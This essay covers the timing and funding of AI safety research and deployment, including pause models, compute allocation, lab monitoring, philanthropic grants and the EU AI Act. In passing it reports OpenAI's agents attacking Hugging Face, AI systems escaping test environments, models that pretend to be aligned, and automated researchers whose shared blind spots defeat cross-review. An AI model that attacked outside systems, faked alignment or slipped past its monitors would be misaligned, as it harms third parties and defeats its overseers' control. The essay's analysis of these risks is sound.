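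The gain also comes slowly. By month 9.2, capability is only about 0.18, and research is 22% more productive than at the start. Of the knowledge gained at that point, 57% survives to the end, compared with 50% of knowledge gained at the start. Research done at month 9.2 therefore leaves the lab with 39% more useful knowledge at the end than the same research done at the start (1.22 × 0.57/0.50 ≈ 1.39), which lowers the risk by only 3.1 more percentage points.

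Only about 6% of the danger in this scenario comes in the first nine months, so waiting that long does little harm. Waiting much longer is very harmful, because capability passes its halfway point after about 15 months and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

The best start date depends heavily on the length of the period. When Gan doubles the period to 36 months, the best start with transfer loss alone moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, but waiting until then instead of starting at once lowers the risk by only about 1 point. With tripled productivity as well, the best start is month 26.1 and the gain is about 6 points. The size of the gain is therefore a better guide than the date, because two very different dates can leave almost the same risk.

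A legal limit on danger can rule out the best date for a pause. If the limit is 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause in the original scenario with both changes has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Knowledge from an earlier pause fades too much to protect the final models, and a later pause starts after the lab has broken the limit. Under the stricter limit of 0.0492 that Gan mainly uses, no 12-month pause is enough by itself, and the lab would also have to put more compute into safety research afterward.

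### Where the numbers come from

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The same group guessed that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that arrangement as a one-year pause and worked backward to find that a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this effect.

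Other forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% estimate for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. A lower total probability would not change the best time to start, which depends only on how the risk is spread over time. Someone who expects serious harm early in the period has more reason to start immediately.

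Like Cook and Corlouer's second model, Gan's leaves out fraud, break-ins and other harms short of losing control. A lab that postponed research would still face those harms.

### Adding the time it takes to install protection

In Gan's model, knowledge protects people as soon as researchers have it. In practice, a lab first has to turn a finding into a working safeguard and fit it to an AI model.

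If knowledge from the pause takes six months to reach working systems, waiting until month 9.2 loses nearly all its advantage over starting at once. In the equations, with tripled productivity and half the knowledge lost, this delay reduces the benefit of starting at once from 44.8 points to about 43.8, and the benefit of waiting until month 9.2 from 47.9 points to about 43.9. The best start moves to around month 5, where the benefit is about 45 points. A lab that pauses early can install what it has learned while capability is still rising slowly. After a late pause, it has to use the more dangerous model for longer without protection, then install safeguards while capability rises quickly.

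Installation also takes people and compute. In the simplest case, productivity is constant and there is no transfer loss. If the lab then spends eight months of an immediate pause on research and four on installation, with no extra protection until the pause ends, the remaining chance of catastrophe is about 29% instead of 15%.

Deployed safeguards also go out of date faster than the research behind them, as probes do when a lab updates its model. Safeguards fitted to an early model may need refitting several times before the most dangerous models arrive. A funder who worries mainly about those later models should therefore pay for lasting research early and save money for deployment. They should still spend some of the deployment budget early, because engineers need practice before they have to work fast. Deploying first and researching later makes more sense for harms that current systems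 already cause.

### When AI does the safety research

The case for waiting would be much stronger if AI could take over safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested this on a limited task. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train models out of one common fault at a time, such as deceiving users, flattering them or giving in to jailbreaks. The agents reliably raised scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

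These faults suit automation because many of them already have public benchmarks, so an agent can check whether a fix worked without asking a person. Where a benchmark exists, funders have good reason to delay paying people to search for small improvements by hand. Funding new benchmarks would do more good, because agents can only improve what people know how to measure.

Researchers have no reliable way to test answers to other important open questions, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot judge, or how to get a model to reveal everything it knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that using AI agents to research such questions could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. A developer might then unknowingly release a dangerous model.

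The paper gives several reasons why mistakes by AI could be harder to catch than those by human researchers. If developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The mistakes may not resemble those that people make, and some solutions may rest on arguments that nobody can follow. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, which makes it less useful to have them check each other. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, all three will miss only 0.8% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same errors.

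The institute's researchers conclude that developers must train agents to do these hard-to-judge tasks reliably. Labs have a weak case for postponing research on how to do this, because they need the answer before they can trust their automated researchers with the rest.

### Checking and installation as the new limit

If AI makes it easier to come up with ideas and run experiments, the bottleneck in safety research may move to later stages, such as checking results and putting them to use. A lab would then have more promising methods than it could test or deploy.

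Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found a similar bottleneck inside an AI lab. By August 2026, AI agents that worked interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to track the agents' work and spending more time monitoring it.

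Suppose a safety method takes six months to develop, three to check and three to install. If AI makes development ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to 6.6, and checking and installation take 91% of that time. Doubling the speed of development from there would save only nine days, while doubling the speed of checking and installation would save three months. At that point, a funder should move money from developing methods to checking and installing them.

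AI can also speed up some of that work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The firm's public list of flaws in other people's software shows only about 4% as fixed. The two counts may not cover equally serious flaws, but Anthropic can change its own systems without waiting for an outside maintainer. Automation may therefore shorten installation most inside large labs and leave the longest delays at companies that depend on others for their software or have few staff to approve changes.

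### Faster safety research and faster AI

AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. If capability research became twice as fast and safety research only one and a half times as fast, each advance in capability would come with 25% less safety research than before. Waiting for better tools helps only if they speed up safety research at least as much as capability research, or if developers slow down when the tools arrive.

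The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but it covers only capability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers reached the estimate after 11 weeks at the company, and that METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered useful to competitors, so outsiders cannot judge how good the estimate is. The estimate is also based on well-specified tests, while safety research includes many questions that nobody can specify so clearly.

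Concern about this imbalance is one reason to seek more time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up.

### What Anthropic's delay bought

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, is a small practical test of this idea. No incident prompted the delay, and WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is still unsatisfactory then.

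The company is using the time both to develop safety methods and to deploy them. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, before it began moving more than 100 others. Some of the work improves the data and training tasks that shape a model's behavior. Much of the rest is deployment, including restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and replacements for software from outside suppliers. One hundred people working on these projects for six weeks would provide about 11.5 years of labor.

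Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can keep improving its methods and start the training from a better position.

Most of the benefit therefore has to come from what the staff accomplish. Gan's scenario shows how much this can matter. A year-long pause lowers the risk by 54.8 points if the lab moves its capability-research compute to safety research, but by only 12.3 points if it uses all its compute to serve customers. (The first figure is lower than the 60.2 points in the table because the lab here uses its growing supply of compute to catch up after the pause.)

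Outsiders can do little to check what Anthropic's delay achieves. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, with the stated purpose of protecting its models from theft. This suggests that the company did change its plans, but also that security was a large part of the reason from the start.

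Anthropic is also trying a different way to gain time. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into more capable ones, but safety researchers may use it at once. This gives them the better tools first, as people who favor waiting want, without making them stop work in the meantime. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

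The rule depends on a clear distinction between safety research and capability research, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as which. A safety team that used the new model to build better training tasks might also make the next model more capable.

A longer pause would probably need an agreement between countries, and waiting for one has risks. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country and a rival six months behind that agree to stop improving their models. Their supply of chips keeps growing, so either could break the agreement and advance faster than before. At the start, the rival would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need less than six. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to about 25 months, because it makes the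 pause more valuable to each country and cheating less attractive.

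## Who pays for research and who pays for deployment

Labs pay for most deployment because they run the systems. Foundations and governments mainly pay for research and testing. The exact split is hard to work out because labs usually report shares of compute, while foundations report the money they have promised.

### What the labs spend

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three sets of figures to help the public track AI development, including how a lab divides its compute. Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share was about 12% for the part of that work driven by AI itself. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on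 people than on compute.

It is unclear how much of this is research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6–12% as safety monitoring, which would make it deployment. Anthropic does a large amount of monitoring. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterward and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people.

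*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half to three quarters of that went to research and development, 6% of the research and development portion would be $300–450 million a quarter, or $1.2–1.8 billion a year. This is a rough estimate because it applies one week's share to a whole year.

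A few years ago the sums were much smaller. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, put the combined safety spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year. It multiplied the estimated size of each safety team by typical pay and doubled the result to cover other expenses. That method probably misses most of the compute labs use to run filters and monitors, so the two figures can't show how fast spending has grown.

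In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Heath (2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) reported that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources toward safety. In September, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that the company now monitored all training runs and had moved 5–10% of its computing resources from training toward safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI says the new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

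The 20% is an ongoing overhead, so it counts as deployment even when the monitored model has no customers yet. At that rate, monitoring takes one sixth of the total compute for the work and its monitoring (20/120). The 5–10% is a change in how OpenAI divides its compute, and it excludes whatever the company was already devoting to safety.

### What foundations and governments spend

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people to work on the problem) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A commitment can cover several years, so grantees will spend less than that in 2026.

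Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares thirteen funders. The table shows the six that expect to give the most this year.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Main interests in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding and policy |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Model safety, resilience to biological and cyber threats, effects on young people |
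| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advising major donors, and its own fund for frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Reducing the risk of human extinction from AI |

The thirteen funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion. The true total is lower because some of the money passes through two funders and is counted twice. Many of the figures are also best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

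Most of the large grants that Coefficient Giving describes pay for research. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will work on alignment, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Another $68 million over three years goes to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. None of these grants pays a company to install or maintain a safeguard in its product.

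Britain supports both research and testing. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the government's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 research projects, or about £450,000 each. It also offers researchers compute and advice from the AI Security Institute's scientists. The £27 million is pooled from backers that include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities, so not all of it is government money. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer gave.

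In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute itself, which tests the most powerful models before release. It also promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million may pay for both designing new tests and running them, so it may not count wholly as funding for either developing methods or deploying them.

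### Pledges and proposed minimums

In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded Superalignment, the team responsible. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* summarizes a later profile in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety.

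Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because it applied to the compute the company had in 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled every year (You). If its compute had grown at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 0.7% of the total three years later (20% ÷ 27).

Other proposals set a minimum share. Gan cites a 2024 appeal by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposes one minimum share of compute for customers and another for transparent safety research. None of these proposals sets a minimum for installing and maintaining safeguards. A lab could therefore meet a research minimum by moving engineers from filter maintenance to research. It could meet a broader minimum with whichever kind of spending it found cheaper.

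Safety's share of a lab's budget can also differ a lot from its share of compute. Suppose a lab has $10 billion for research and development, of which $8 billion goes to compute and $2 billion to staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute money and 20% of the staff money, it gets $880 million, or 8.8% of the budget. The lab would need to spend almost four times as much on safety to reach a third of the budget.

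*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check such shares. Each company would log every computing job, including its type and the model and data it used, and publish the share of compute that went to capabilities research. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement to slow down, with 51% going to customers. The log lists monitoring separately from research, so the same records could support a minimum for each. A rule would still have to specify how to classify a job that does both.

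### What a grant adds

Additionality is what a grant achieves beyond what would have happened without it. If a foundation gives a lab $10 million for a monitor, and the lab would have spent $8 million of its own money on it anyway, the grant adds only $2 million to spending on monitoring. The lab can spend the $8 million it saved on anything, including more powerful models.

A lab has its own reasons to install safeguards, since they protect its reputation, prevent lawsuits and can allow it to sell a model that it would otherwise hold back. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* to install, is worth *b* to the lab, and is worth *e* to everyone else. If *b* is at least as large as *c*, the lab should install it unaided and a grant adds nothing. If *b* is smaller, the funder only has to cover the difference, so

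public benefit per dollar of grant = *e* / (*c* − *b*).

With *c* = $5 million, *b* = $4 million and *e* = $10 million, a $1 million grant produces $10 million of public benefit. But only the lab knows *b*, and it has reason to understate it. If the safeguard was worth $6 million to the lab, the lab would have paid for it anyway, and the funder has wasted the $1 million.

Unlike deployment, research also helps a lab's competitors if the lab publishes the method. Suppose a method costs $5 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of ten labs. Its total value is $10 million, but any lab that paid for it alone would lose $4 million. An outside funder who pays the $5 million is therefore probably funding a method that would not otherwise be developed. This suggests that labs should pay for deployment and outsiders for research.

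Labs already have good reason to fund some research themselves, such as work on cheaper filters, which reduce their own computing bills. Outside funders add more by paying for work that labs can't profit from or can't credibly do themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI called in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Redwood depends on philanthropy, and The Next Web reports that Coefficient had awarded it about $36.6 million the previous November for research on AI control and on models that pretend to be aligned. OpenAI could easily have paid for an investigation, but the public has more reason to trust investigators who don't depend on the company for their income.

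The money could not guarantee full access. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety employee complains that the company limited the investigation's scope and left important questions unanswered.

Grants also add less when they move people from one safety job to another. Coefficient Giving wants more people to start safety organizations, especially people now at frontier AI companies. If an engineer who maintains a lab's monitors leaves to do research, the lab loses that maintenance work until it finds a replacement. The grant might still be worthwhile, but a funder that counts only the new organization's work will overestimate the grant's benefit.

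### When labs and small firms do not pay

Leaving deployment to the labs works only if they do it. The former employee writing in DT Next argues that the largest companies could take simple steps now to avoid the worst outcomes. The writer's nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, graded frontier companies' safety practices and gave none higher than a C-plus. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, says in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* that the company fixes problems only once they emerge.

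Both are critics of their former employer, but OpenAI's behavior supports them. It already had monitors that could have revealed the attack, and it found the compute to run more of them within weeks of the attack becoming public. Money was evidently not the main obstacle, so a grant to install the monitors earlier would probably have been the wrong remedy. Outsiders can do more by putting pressure on companies that neglect safeguards, for example by paying for investigations, public ratings or work on laws, although those companies may then choose safeguards that look good over those that work best.

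The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to pay for checks directly. It has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which frontier labs would examine one another's security before releasing models. The prize covers risks such as theft from a lab and AI systems escaping their test environments. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, will contribute at least $5 million. Such a prize might make a big difference because no lab has much reason to be the first to let a competitor inspect it.

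Small firms that build on other companies' models may want a safeguard but be unable to afford it. At the earlier illustrative costs of $300,000 for integration and $100,000 a year for upkeep, a firm would pay $600,000 over three years. Paying this for 1,000 firms would cost a funder $600 million. If the funder instead spent $20 million on a shared tool that halved the integration cost, the firms would save $150 million in total. Each would still have to pay $450,000, so the tool would help most with firms that were already close to affording the safeguard.

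A shared tool also needs upkeep, and no single user has much reason to pay for it. Suppose 500 firms use a free filter that costs $400,000 a year to maintain and is worth $5,000 a year to each. Its total value is $2.5 million a year, but no firm would pay $400,000 to keep something worth $5,000. Most of the benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed had stopped updating their tests for similar reasons. This upkeep counts as deployment, but it has the same funding problem as research. Outside funders should therefore ask whether many organizations share the benefit, and worry less about whether the work is new.

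Philanthropists are badly placed to fund many small installations because they have too few staff to assess that many proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. It says a new grantmaker can expect to distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. A grantmaker who distributed $30 million in grants of $600,000 would have to assess 50 firms that year and then check whether they had maintained their safeguards. A single large research grant takes far less time. A funder could avoid this difficulty by paying a specialist organization to select and help the firms.

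Some future philanthropic funding also depends on the labs' success. The Next Web reports that one projection of future giving assumes Anthropic and OpenAI will complete their planned stock-market listings. Philanthropy would then grow fastest when the labs could most easily pay for their own safeguards, and a slump in AI shares could reduce both sources of funding at once.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

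Even a lab that pays for safety research itself has to take the extra compute from other uses. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether it should come from customers or from research into more powerful models. The 18-month scenario is the same as in Gan's work on pauses and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The lab starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. A regulator tries to reduce the danger while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

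Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but does not slow AI development. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs capability research and can give some or all of that compute to customers. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but it also means using each dangerous model for longer. In the main scenario, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the danger of longer use, and taking compute from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking the same amount from customers.

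The more efficient source is the one that removes more danger per unit of service customers lose. The table uses the units of Gan's model.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
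| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

The answer therefore depends on how much compute customers will receive once development is finished. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute is worth twice as much. At the point where Gan compares the two sources, customers have 35.2% of the compute. The sources are equally good if finishing development would raise the value of service by 34.3%, which requires a customer share of

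35.2% × 1.343² ≈ 63.5%.

The lab should take the extra compute from customers now if they would get more than 63.5%. If they would get less, they would lose little from a delay, and taking the compute from capability research would sacrifice less. Customers would have 95% if they could use all the freed compute and would stay at 45% if they could use none of it.

The 63.5% threshold assumes that customers can lose service worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. If the limit is 34.5%, the threshold rises above 100%, so taking compute from capability research always does less harm than taking it from customers. Customers have by then lost so much service that losing more would hurt them badly. Taking compute from capability research also always does less harm if it starts with more than 64% of the lab's compute, because a small cut then causes little delay.

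Real labs may be in that position. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include free users and internal use as well as research, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%.

The timing of safety research matters almost as much as the amount of compute it gets. If customers give up a constant share, safety research gets 14.8% of all compute and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and gradually returns to 5%, the chance falls to 51%, for the same total loss of service. Early research protects for longer. It also takes less service away from customers, because the lab has less compute at first and its models are less useful. Waiting would be better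 only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period.

If the original chance of catastrophe is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Both results and Gan's work on pauses depend on the same guess about the effect of safety research.

The extra compute is only for research, and deployment could also take a lot of compute. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If monitoring customers' requests added the same proportion, the 45% of the lab's compute that goes to customers would be split into 37.5% for serving requests and 7.5% for monitoring them. That 7.5% is more than the scenario's original 5% for all safety research.

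### Making firms pay by law

A law can make companies pay to deploy safety methods that they would otherwise neglect. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. The company that supplies the system has to manage its risks, test it and document how it works. The organization that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, keep its automatic records for at least six months and report any serious incident the organization discovers.

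Nearly all the deployer's duties are upkeep, which takes staff time for as long as the system is in use. The deployer or its customers pay for this work, rather than a safety funder. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A 10% chance of a €15 million fine is an expected loss of €1.5 million, so avoiding it justifies a safeguard that costs a firm €1 million more than it is otherwise worth to the firm.

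The duties have not started yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. A firm that expected to spend €300,000 a year on these duties can therefore put off about €400,000 of spending under the 16-month delay and €300,000 under the 12-month delay.

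The delay also affects what a grant can add. Until the duties begin, an outside grant to train hospital staff to oversee an AI system may fund work that would not otherwise happen. Afterward, the same grant would mostly replace money the hospital has to spend anyway. Shared training materials and monitoring tools would stay useful after the deadline because they would lower costs for every organization that has to comply.
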